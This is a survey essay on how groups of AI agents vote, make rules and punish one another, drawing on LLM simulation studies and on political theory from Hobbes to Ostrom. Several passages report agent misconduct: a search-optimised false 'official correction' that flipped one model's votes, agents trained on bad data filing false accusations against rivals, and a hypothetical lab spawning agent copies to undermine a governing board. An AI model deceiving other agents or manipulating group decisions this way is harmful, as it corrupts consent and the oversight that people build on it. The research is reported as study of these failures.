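Agents can also vote for a leader and let the winner set the plan. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same fishery, with groups of eight or twenty agents and the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts made four agents in each group candidates and gave each a character, ranging from altruistic to competitive. In every round, each candidate published a plan and the other agents voted. The candidate with the most votes won, but every agent then chose its own catch in private.

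On average, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. They also did better on average than groups with a fixed leader, but results under fixed leaders varied widely. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the total catch averaged 221 under a fixed "prosocial" leader, 179 under elected leaders, 118 with no leader and 101 under a fixed competitive leader. Elections did no better than appointing a good leader, but they let groups avoid a bad one, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

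Some of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the agents' personalities rather than from voting. In an eight-agent group with elections, half the members had personalities, often generous ones, while every member of a leaderless group was neutral. Altruistic candidates caught few fish whether or not they won, which left more in the lake.

### Laws that change nothing

The winner of these elections could not make anyone follow the plan. In other simulations, votes had even less effect on the voters.

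*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) adapted Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. Agents running on ten open models proposed laws for four dilemmas about regulating AI, argued for them and voted, but the winning laws never took effect. A winning proposal earned its author ten points. In groups where every agent ran on Llama 2, agents voted for their own proposals 87% of the time, while in mixed groups no model did so more than 44% of the time. These rates are weak evidence of what the agents thought of the laws, because each agent also earned five points if every agent voted for its own proposal.

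*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state whose citizens, legislators and prime minister were AI agents with traumatic memories and hidden agendas. The agents then faced a budget crisis and a water shortage. A program scored their speeches and bills for signs of clinging to power, such as proposals to silence the opposition. The score fell from 1.85 to 0.92 when the legislators had a charter of principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate. But the charter was part of the legislators' prompts, so the lower scores may be partly due to agents using the language their prompts recommend. The study also ran each arrangement only a few times. Rehm notes that the software attached no consequences to the elections.

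*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents living under laws that carried penalties. One language model reviewed disputes between the agents and changed laws that protected them too little. Other models judged whether an agent had broken the law and set the penalty. They could punish an agent only under an existing law, though the researchers could make the judge corrupt. The agents had no vote on the laws.

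| Experiment | Who approved the rule or plan? | Did the outcome bind the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehm | A majority of the agents | Yes, the software carried out each law |
| Faulkner and colleagues | The voters, by choosing a leader | No, each agent chose its own catch |
| Hota and Jokinen | The agents, by voting | No, it only changed the score |
| Srinivasan and Patapati | Legislators | No, the software carried out nothing |
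| Wang and colleagues | A separate language model | Yes, through simulated penalties |

None of the five experiments had agents acting for different principals. Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity for agents that do. Agents with different owners would write laws as programs on a public blockchain, ordinary software would carry them out, and people would judge disputes. People would also write the founding rules, which agents could not alter, and each agent would be traceable to a responsible person. In April 2026 Ruan and Zhang announced an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, but Rehm wrote in September that they had reported no completed evaluation.

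### The same law on different ballots

To find out why expulsion laws failed, Rehm had the eight models vote, on separate ballots, on edited versions of a law that had passed in one of the games. If the fish stock fell to a set level, the law capped everyone's catch and expelled any agent that had too little to live on. In one version, the stock was already below that level, so the preview named the agent it would expel. In another, the level was ten fish, well below the current stock, so the law would have no effect yet and there was no preview. The models approved the first version 8% of the time and the second 55%.

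The two laws differ in substance as well as wording. The first certainly expels an agent, while the second does so only if things get much worse, so a voter can sensibly reject the first and accept the second. In the full games, 28 of the 31 expulsion laws that passed with a named victim were in runs that later expelled someone, compared with 24 of the 66 that passed without one.

A follow-up separated the timing from the naming:

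| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Law expels an agent immediately | 15.0% approval | 9.3% approval |
| Law may expel an agent later | 55.0% approval | 33.0% approval |

Timing had a larger effect than naming, which mattered mostly when the voter was the victim. For laws that might expel someone later, naming cut approval from 54% to 15% when the voter was at risk, but only from 56% to 51% when another agent was.

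The voters could have worked this out without the name, because every ballot listed each agent's last catch and only one agent had caught too little. Two thirds of those who saw the unnamed, delayed version mentioned in their reasons that the law could expel somebody. When the ballot showed the program instead of the summary, 80% mentioned it and approval fell to 35%, still far above the 4% for the program that expelled a named agent immediately. Many voters apparently noticed that the law could expel someone, but not that they would be the one expelled.

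In one of the full games, five agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B unanimously passed a law that expelled four of them two rounds later. The law's preview had listed all five as active.

### Telling an agent what to want

In another set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept the law the same and varied the notes at the top of the voter's prompt. The law expelled one named agent immediately. In the harshest conditions, voters with no note accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. That rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first.

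Rehm attributes this swing to a single sentence, but each note has several, and the two notes push in opposite directions. The first also praises voters who accept expulsions for the good of the group and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm therefore accepts that the first note's effect is an upper limit on what framing can do.

Another note informed voters that expulsion required a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning. With this note, approval for expelling another agent, averaged over all conditions, fell from 50% to 22.5%. This was a sensible response, because the proposed law met none of these requirements. Approval fell only to 40% when a note told voters that the expelled agent would not survive.

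When fish were plentiful, few voters accepted their own expulsion, and the note about duty made little difference. Under every note, voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, so they usually had one whether they voted yes or no.

### What is a yes vote worth?

Even if AI agents can consent, Simmons's requirement that people consent knowingly counts against treating some of these votes as consent. An agent that approves a law without realising that the law will expel it has not knowingly accepted its own expulsion. At most, its vote is evidence that it accepts the rule in general.

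This ignorance may have an advantage, because a voter that doesn't know whom a law will hit has less chance to favour itself. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society, and the US Constitution forbids legislatures to pass laws that punish named people. This is a fair defence of the delayed laws in the full games, where who was harmed could depend on later catches. The defence is weaker for the separate ballots, because they already contained the figures that identified the victim, and the voters had missed them rather than judged impartially between possible futures.

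Suppose an agent voted for its own expulsion in the harshest conditions, and its prompt contained either the note about duty or the one about survival, with equal probability. The vote makes it about 97% likely that the prompt contained the note about duty. Because the vote depends so heavily on the note, it is poor evidence of any settled view the agent holds.

That may not matter if the agent is a delegate. If the fifth laboratory writes "accept any cap that keeps the cluster running" in its agent's prompt, a yes vote reflects what the laboratory wanted, but if the same sentence came in a message from the coordinator, the vote would reflect what the coordinator wanted. So an agent's yes is evidence of its principal's consent only if the principal chose or accepted the words that led to it. The record may not show who chose or accepted them. If agents' summaries keep only conclusions, as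 in the AI Village, a later agent might find the result of a vote without the note that decided it.

False information is worse. Rehm used software to search for a message that would change the vote of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The resulting message, presented as an official correction, falsely claimed that the fish were running out, that the agent facing expulsion had agreed to go, and that this agent would get support afterwards. On 40 new pairs of ballots, approval rose from 3 votes to 37. The test covered only one model and used a message designed to deceive it, but most people would regard consent obtained by such lies as void.

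Human votes also depend on framing, but few people think this means elections aren't binding. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options described how many people would be saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. When the same options described how many would die, 22% chose the certain outcome.

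The reply is strong, and these experiments don't show that agents are more easily swayed than people. The swing from 2.5% to 91% is larger than the one Tversky and Kahneman found, but it came from notes that told the voters what to value, while the two descriptions in their study gave the same facts. The effect of naming the voter is a closer comparison, and that effect was 39 percentage points, which is smaller than theirs.

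The operator of a group of AI agents can write almost everything that each voter reads, whereas human voters usually hear from rival campaigns and have time to talk to people who disagree. If the agents all run on one model, a slanted sentence will tend to move them in the same direction. Democracies also have some protection against slanted questions. Before Britain's 2016 referendum, the Electoral Commission advised against asking only whether the country should remain in the European Union, and the final question offered "leave" as well.

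The reply is also a better defence of the authority of elections than of consent. On Christiano's account, losers must comply because everyone had an equal say, which doesn't require each yes vote to be a considered judgment. Agents' votes could bind their laboratories for a similar reason. But the laboratories would not have an equal say if one of them wrote the ballot to suit itself, so all five would need to agree on its wording, or at least be able to object to it.

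A laboratory could also check its agent's vote by putting the same ballot to fresh copies of the agent in several fair wordings, as Rehm did. This is hardly possible with people, because they remember questions they have already answered. If the agent accepts the cap every time, the laboratory has some reason to rely on its vote. If the answer changes with the wording, one of the researchers should decide how to vote.

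## How can rules hold when no one is in charge?

Thomas Hobbes thought that an agreement was worth little unless somebody could enforce it. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan*. If two enemies agree to lay down their weapons, whoever does so first has no assurance that the other will follow, so neither has good reason to go first. Hobbes concluded that they need a sovereign, a person or assembly strong enough to punish whoever breaks the agreement by more than they would gain from breaking it.

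In Rehm's fishery, the software took the place of a sovereign by carrying out every law that passed. Suppose the five laboratories have no such software. They have all agreed to a cap of ten hours a day, so none of them disputes that it binds them, but the cluster's operator refuses to enforce it. On Hobbes's view, each laboratory should expect the others to exceed the cap, and should exceed it too.

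Even Hobbes, who thought agreements needed a sovereign to enforce them, gave a reason to think they can hold without one. He imagined a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replied that people need allies to survive, and that no group will knowingly accept someone who breaks his agreements. The threat of exclusion works without a sovereign as long as other people find out what he did and can refuse to deal with him.

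### Making a breach unprofitable

Suppose a laboratory gains three hours of machine time by exceeding the cap, and the others notice half of such breaches. If they penalize every breach they notice, the laboratory loses half the penalty on average, so the penalty must be at least six hours to make the breach unprofitable. A four-hour penalty is larger than the gain, but a laboratory that broke the rule every day would still net an average of one hour per breach.

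Mistaken accusations raise the minimum penalty. If the others also penalise a laboratory on 10% of the days when it keeps to the cap, breaking the cap raises its chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%. The penalty then has to be at least 7.5 hours.

Losing future cooperation can serve as the penalty instead of a fine. Suppose the laboratories often swap time slots, which saves each of them an hour a day, and they stop swapping with anyone they catch breaking the rule. If there is a 90% chance each day that the arrangement will last another day, a laboratory can expect nine more days of swaps. Getting caught would lose it nine hours, which is more than the six needed to deter a breach. If the chance is only 80%, it can expect to lose four hours, so breaking the rule is worthwhile.

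Game theorists have proved a general version of this, called the folk theorem. If people deal with one another indefinitely and care enough about the future, such threats can sustain a huge range of arrangements. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) stress in *Normative Modules* that, with so many possible arrangements, people still have to settle on the same one, including when to punish and how much. For example, one laboratory might count the hours a crashed job used while another ignored them. The two would then disagree about who had broken the cap, and their penalties would not reliably deter anyone.

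### Who pays for the punishment?

A laboratory that refuses to swap slots also loses the benefit of the swap. Suppose that one of the four could bring the fifth back under the cap by giving up two hours, and that this would save each of the four an hour. Together they would save four hours, but the laboratory that acted would give up two and save only one, so each would rather one of the others did it. This is second-order free riding, in which the four hope to benefit from one another's willingness to punish the fifth for taking advantage of their restraint.

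The group could also punish members who fail to punish, but that would also burden whoever did it. In a 1992 model, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that this arrangement can be stable once it is common enough. Everyone then punishes to avoid being punished, and breaches are rare, so nobody has to punish often. But the same mechanism can sustain any rule, including one that benefits nobody. The paper's title says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)".

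### People who punish at their own expense

People often punish even when they cannot gain by it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in an experiment with 240 students, published in 2002. In groups of four, each student received 20 units of money and could put any of it into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each member, so the group gained from a contribution but the contributor lost. In some rounds, students could pay one unit to have three units deducted from another member. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that no two students met again, so a punisher could not benefit if the punished student later contributed more.

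In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, about 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose over time when students could punish and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter thought anger at free riders explained much of the punishment. This anger can overcome second-order free riding, in which people leave the punishing to others, but software has no such motive unless somebody gives it one, deliberately or through training.

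People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that in some, including Athens and Muscat, many participants punished people who had contributed *more* than they had themselves. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that "metanorms", informal rules about how to enforce other rules, vary substantially across societies. It also helps if the target knows what the punishment is for. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment does more for cooperation when people combine it with a message about the norm, the rule of conduct that group members expect one another to follow.

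Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested Hobbes's claim more directly in "Covenants With and Without a Sword" (1992). Groups of eight students divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The table gives approximate average results for groups with many tokens, as a share of the maximum possible gain from the shared investment.

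| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Pay a fee to fine others, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could only talk did far better than Hobbes would have predicted, although nobody had to keep their promises. Groups that could fine but not talk ended up worse off than groups that could do neither, because the fees and fines cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. The groups that chose to have fines did best, but there were only a few of them, and they may have been more cooperative from the start. The students decided whom to punish, but the experimenters collected every fine, so the students never had to make an unwilling person pay.

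### Commons that last

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, some for centuries. Many enforced their rules with little money or effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture than he could feed over the winter. The official who caught offenders kept half of each fine. On some Spanish canals, farmers took water in turn, so the farmer who was waiting had a good reason to watch the one whose turn was ending.

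Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with ones that had failed, and found eight design principles in the lasting ones:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users' duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
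5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of the offences.
6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, users organise these tasks in several layers.

Ostrom argued that the fifth principle can work even when the first penalty is too small to deter a breach, such as one hour for a breach worth three, because most users will keep to a rule as long as they believe that most others do. A small penalty reminds the offender that people are watching and assures everyone else that they are not the only ones complying. It also does little harm to someone who broke the rule by mistake or in an emergency.

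Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles. Most of the evidence comes from comparing successes and failures, so it does not prove that a group which adopts all eight will succeed. The seventh principle also limits how far these cases count against Hobbes, because in many of them a government could have intervened. The laboratories would be in a similar position, since the operator still controls the machine even if it leaves the cap to them.

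### A public answer to what counts as wrong

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast complain that most accounts of law assume either that some authority can penalise people or that people are naturally inclined to obey. To avoid both assumptions, they built a mathematical model in *What is Law?* (2012) in which self-interested people enforce rules themselves, with help from an institution that has no power to punish anyone.

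Two buyers in the model regularly pay the same seller in advance. The seller can sometimes save money, for instance by using a cheaper delivery service. Some of these savings make the goods worthless to a particular buyer, but only that buyer can tell which. Suppose a saving is worth 3 to the seller and each buyer's next purchase is worth 2. A boycott by one buyer would cost the seller only 2, so deterring the seller takes a joint boycott, which would cost it 4.

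Each buyer has two reasons not to join a boycott on the other's behalf. It cannot tell whether the other's complaint is fair, and it would give up a useful purchase over a wrong that did not affect it. The institution removes the uncertainty by announcing whether the seller's conduct was wrongful, and it gives enough reasons for everyone to predict how it would judge similar cases. Both buyers boycott the seller for one period whenever the verdict is "wrongful".

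Both buyers have a selfish reason to boycott the seller after the institution rules against it. If one of them keeps buying, the other buyer and the seller conclude that it no longer thinks the institution's standard is worth defending. The other buyer then gives up on boycotts, and the seller can cut corners freely. Each buyer therefore has reason to join the boycott, despite what it loses by not buying, to preserve its own protection.

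Let *V* be what the goods are worth to a buyer and *P* the price. Let θ be the chance of a worthless delivery when nothing deters the seller, and δ the value of a unit of profit in the next period compared with one now. The institution condemns a share *r* of the conduct that this buyer considers wrongful. If the other buyer is sure to join in, boycotting is worthwhile when

*r* ≥ (1 − δ)[(1 − θ)*V* − *P*] / (δθ*V*).

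With *V* at 10, *P* at 6 and θ at 0.2, a boycott costs the buyer an expected profit of 2, and deterrence saves it 2*r* in every later period. If δ is 0.9, the later periods are worth nine present ones. The boycott therefore pays when 18*r* is at least 2, which means the institution has to agree with the buyer about at least one wrong in nine. If δ is 0.5, it has to agree about every wrong. Doubt about whether the other buyer will join raises the requirement.

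Hadfield and Weingast's model avoids second-order free riding, where people leave the punishing to others, because a boycott works only if every buyer joins. In a group of fifty, though, a boycott might succeed with forty-nine members, so any one of them could quietly keep buying. Hadfield and Weingast prove that their arrangement can be stable, but they do not explain how a group would reach it, and a group in which nobody ever boycotts is also stable.

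### Authority without force

Hadfield and Weingast give medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush as examples of legal order without central enforcement. In Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker recited the law but left enforcement to private individuals. Such an official's word had authority largely because everyone expected everyone else to act on it.

In the model, an institution keeps this position only if it issues a single set of public verdicts, because buyers who follow different verdicts will not boycott together. Its standards must be general and impersonal, so that a buyer who defends them today can expect protection tomorrow. They must also be fairly stable, or buyers could learn nothing about the next boycott from today's. And the institution must be open to new arguments, so that people with unusual needs have a reason to keep supporting it.

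Legal philosophers often list similar qualities as virtues of the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast argue that an institution needs them for a more practical reason, which is that people who enforce its verdicts voluntarily can stop. On the cluster, a small board with no access to the scheduler could publish who had exceeded the cap each day and why. If the board never upheld the fifth laboratory's complaints about interrupted jobs, that laboratory would have little reason to help enforce its other decisions.

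All this gives the board de facto authority, but de facto authority does not alone give it a right to be obeyed. A merchants' guild could treat its members fairly and still organise boycotts of traders because of their religion. The laboratories' duty to respect the board would have to come from something else, such as their agreement to the cap.

### Rules that agents cannot break

Computer scientists were working on rules for groups of software agents long before language models. They call a group of agents under explicit norms a normative multi-agent system. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn that developers of newer agents may waste effort on problems this older research has already addressed.

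*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) sets out the field's usual distinctions. *Regimentation* makes a forbidden act impossible, while *enforcement* leaves it possible but has somebody watch for breaches and penalise them. *Meta-governance* is the process of revising rules that work badly. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes the same choice between a controller that stops forbidden actions and agents that reward or penalise one another.

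If the operator relented and set the scheduler to reject any job above the cap, that would be regimentation. Nobody would need to detect or punish breaches, and even an agent that existed for only a minute would have to comply. Regimentation is much easier with software than with people, because everything an agent does on the cluster has to pass through a program that can block it.

But a scheduler can block only what it can detect. It can count hours, but it cannot reliably detect an unfair request. It would also reject a job that exceeded the cap for a good reason, such as saving data from a failing disk. Under enforcement, a laboratory could run that job and explain itself afterwards. Regimentation also puts somebody in charge, because whoever can edit the scheduler's code has the power that Hobbes gave to the sovereign.

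Enforcement depends on monitoring, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe as a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where a monitor sees only part of what agents do. A sensible compromise is to block acts that are easy to recognise and almost never justified, such as deleting another laboratory's files, and to police the rest.

### When an act counts

Some rules determine what an act achieves, rather than whether an agent may do it. For example, a couple are married if a registrar declares them married, but not if a guest says the same words. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of this *institutional power* in 1996. They used a relation that holds, roughly, when one act counts as another under an institution's rules, as the registrar's declaration counts as marrying the couple.

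Power in this sense differs from both permission and physical ability. A registrar whose employer forbids Sunday weddings can still perform a valid one, and then be disciplined for it. A wedding guest can say the same words, and may well be allowed to, but has no power to marry a couple. On OpenAI's message board, any agent could write VETO, but no rule established whose veto counted.

Institutional power offers an easy way to enforce rules on agents. If a laboratory breaks the cap, the others can suspend its power to request machine time instead of trying to collect a fine. Its agent can still send messages, but they no longer count as requests, so the scheduler ignores them.

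Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis used this idea in a 2012 paper that turned six of Ostrom's eight principles into formal rules. They wrote the rules in the event calculus, a logic that tracks which facts are true at each moment and how events change them. Rules for the cluster might say that a member can request hours if it has not already done so that day and is not suspended. A confirmed breach would add one to the member's count of offences. One offence would mean a one-day suspension of its power to make requests, three would end its membership, and a successful appeal would take one off the count. After every event, a computer could work out which members had which powers.

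In simulations by Pitt and colleagues, Ostrom's principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. But the researchers had programmed the agents' behaviour, so the simulations tested whether the rules could cope with cheating and error, not whether agents would choose to comply. The researchers also left out Ostrom's last two principles, which concern governments and larger systems. Agents that belong to several firms would probably need those as well.

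### Poisonous berries and pointless taboos

Later researchers let agents learn whether to obey and punish. Their early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with almost random behaviour and gradually does more of what earns it points. These results are dated because the agents were small programs without language, quite unlike the agents that companies run today.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put eight agents at a time in a simulated field with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth four points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only one point from each berry. The delay made the cause hard to discover. Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. Other groups had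 this taboo and a second one on a harmless berry, and the researchers called the second taboo a "silly rule".

Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another, with these results in points:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had broken a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Had not broken a taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry unless their group had a taboo against eating it. In groups with the taboo, agents first learned to punish only offenders and then learned to avoid the berry. Groups with a second, pointless taboo avoided the poisonous berry even better, and once they had learned to punish only offenders, they kept doing so. Some groups with a single taboo went back to punishing the innocent.

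Köster and colleagues suggest that the silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing and more chances to see punishment. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had earlier reported a similar result from a mathematical model, in which groups with more silly rules earned more, provided that the rules caused no losses themselves. In the berry experiment the rules did cause losses, and the extra taboo clearly raised the group's total score only in the middle of training. Later, the losses from pointless punishment apparently cancelled the benefit.

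Second-order free riding could not arise in this experiment because the game gave 15 points to anyone who punished an offender. Similarly, the official in Törbel kept half the fine. The game also defined what was taboo and marked the offenders, so the agents never had to agree on what counted as wrong.

### Learning from other agents' punishments

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) removed the fixed taboos. Its agents could see every punishment in the group and what the punished agent had been doing. Each agent learned from this record to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It then received a small bonus for punishing in line with its prediction and a larger penalty for punishing against it.

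In one of the two games, agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents got twice as many points from red berries, and the other half got twice as many from green. Any agent could also leave the planting to others and just eat.

Groups of these agents settled on one colour more often than groups of ordinary learning agents did, and earned more even after subtracting the rewards lost to punishment. They did not punish more often in this game, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished and when. If they happened to punish one kind of planting slightly more at first, everyone learned to expect this and joined in, which made that punishment more common. Some groups ended up enforcing blue, a colour that no agent preferred.

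The blue groups show why we should not infer that a rule is legitimate just because it is stably enforced. Every agent in such a group followed the rule and helped punish those who broke it, but a rule favouring red or green would have served all of them at least as well, and half of them much better. Consent cannot explain the rule either, because no agent chose it or had a chance to reject it.

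In the other game, agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. They did worse when they learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, which supports Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on public standards. Most of the gains also disappeared unless the researchers stopped the agents from revising their idea of the norm partway through training. One possible reason is that agents stopped seeing examples of a behaviour once punishment had suppressed it, and forgot that it was wrong.

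This experiment also had a built-in solution to second-order free riding, because the agents earned their bonus for punishing whether or not it helped them or the group. A developer could give a similar motive to agents that use a shared cluster, but each laboratory would do better if only the other laboratories' agents had it.

### Which chieftain counts?

Sarkar and colleagues moved from small learning programs to a language model, placing an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, in a simulated farming village. They told it to "be a good citizen". At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong fruit. The GPT-4 agent had to work out which chieftain, if any, the villagers treated as an authority.

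The researchers gave some newcomers a *normative module*. Before acting, a newcomer with this module predicted whether the villagers would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then compared these predictions with what happened, using a standard method called the weighted majority algorithm. In a simple version, every chieftain starts with a weight of one, which halves each time that chieftain's view fails to match the villagers' reaction. After three mismatches the weight is an eighth, and the newcomer largely ignores that chieftain.

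In one test, the only chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but all the villagers picked something else. The newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain when there was just one villager, but almost never when there were five. With five villagers, a newcomer without the module still kept picking apples despite the criticism. In another test, the villagers all followed the same one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit.

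Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and the villagers followed fixed programs, so the order could never break down. The module also detects only de facto authority, so a newcomer would follow a usurper as readily as a rightful chieftain if the villagers did. On the cluster, the fifth laboratory could exploit this by starting twenty copies of its agent to criticise anyone who followed the board.

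A newcomer can learn which institution a group follows only if there is one. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for institutions among the agents that people run on OpenClaw, an open system with no central coordinator. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for them, though only about 12% were active during the period one study examined. Ruan checked for 64 functions that a working society should have, according to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and found evidence of at most 19% of them. The agents had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. Other reasonable ways of scoring gave figures from 17 to 30%, and the list depends on Parsons's theory, which many sociologists reject. Ruan also proposes a set of institutions to fill the gap, and so has some interest in finding a large one.

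## Do sanctions between AI agents work, and when are they justified?

The threat of a penalty can get parties to keep an agreement, but only if somebody imposes the penalty. Many people will do this even at a loss to themselves, partly out of anger. It is less clear whether agents built on language models will. They are trained on a vast amount of human writing about cheats and revenge, but they can also calculate that they would lose more than they gain by punishing someone.

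### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play fifteen rounds of a game about contributing to a common pool. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60% before the members shared it equally, whatever each had put in. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three. The agents could not talk, and the researchers relabelled them every round so that none could build a reputation.

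| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Penalties for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
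| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |

The four models at the top answer without reasoning at length first, and the other five are reasoning models. All nine are now old. The researchers ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which they could afford to run only once.

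The paper's title attributes the result to reasoning, but the two sets of models also differ in how their makers trained them. o3-mini contributed more when the researchers let it reason for longer. Newer reasoning models also differ from one another. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that in the last round of a repeated game without sanctions, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated with generous partners and GPT 5.2 always defected.

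It is also unclear whether penalties produced the cooperation. Three of the four most cooperative models almost always joined the group with sanctions and then hardly punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make these agents cooperate, or they may have been ready to cooperate anyway. Penalties did some harm. Agents running on o3-mini at its high setting earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

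Teo (2026) ran a more direct test in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, comparing the same game with and without penalties for six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5. The chance to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish agents that had given *more*, while the largest leaned towards punishing those that had given less. The paper is one author's working draft about one family of models, and it does not replicate the earlier experiment because the agents could not choose their group. In contrast, *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a case in which penalties raised contributions, which stayed high after the punishing stopped.

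Agents may also prefer to leave punishment to somebody else. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should have. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for the system or an overseer to impose. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

### Accusation as a weapon

The easiest way for an overseer to find out who broke the rules is to let agents report one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when some of them lie. In three simulations, agents marketed products to simulated users, competed as chatbots, or fished from a shared lake. The agents had rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive claims. Half the agents in each group were bad actors that the researchers had either instructed to win aggressively or trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated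 to reporting.

Under the simplest scheme, one report removed an agent from the game. The agents trained on bad advice and code filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the scheme removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, however, the same agents reported mostly real offences. An agent that overfishes harms all the others, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the actual offender.

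Ye and Steinhardt then compared five schemes in twelve settings. A score of 1 means a scheme was no better than chance at removing offenders while sparing the innocent.

| Scheme | Lowest score | Settings in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 0 |
| Have a small language model check each report | 0.92 | 2 |
| Check, and remove the accuser if the report is false | 0.72 | 5 |
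| Weigh reports by the accuser's record | 1.25 | 1 |
| Weigh reports by record, with growing penalties for false ones | 1.77 | 4 |

Removing false accusers worked very well against agents that lied constantly, and it came first in more settings than any other scheme. It did worse than chance in one setting because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose accurate reports the checker had wrongly rejected. The last scheme, called an escalating reputation vote, came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings. It is therefore the best choice when the kind of bad actor is unknown.

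It works as follows. If *v* of an agent's reports have proved true and *f* have proved false, its reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *k* sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. Agents with worse records can trigger one only if their combined reputations reach 2/3. The accused leaves the game only if the check confirms the offence. False accusers lose influence but stay in, so an honest mistake does little damage.

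The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among true ones. An agent with ten of each would have a reputation of 0.52 if true and false reports counted equally. With *k* at 3, its reputation is 0.07, and it would take ten such agents to trigger one check.

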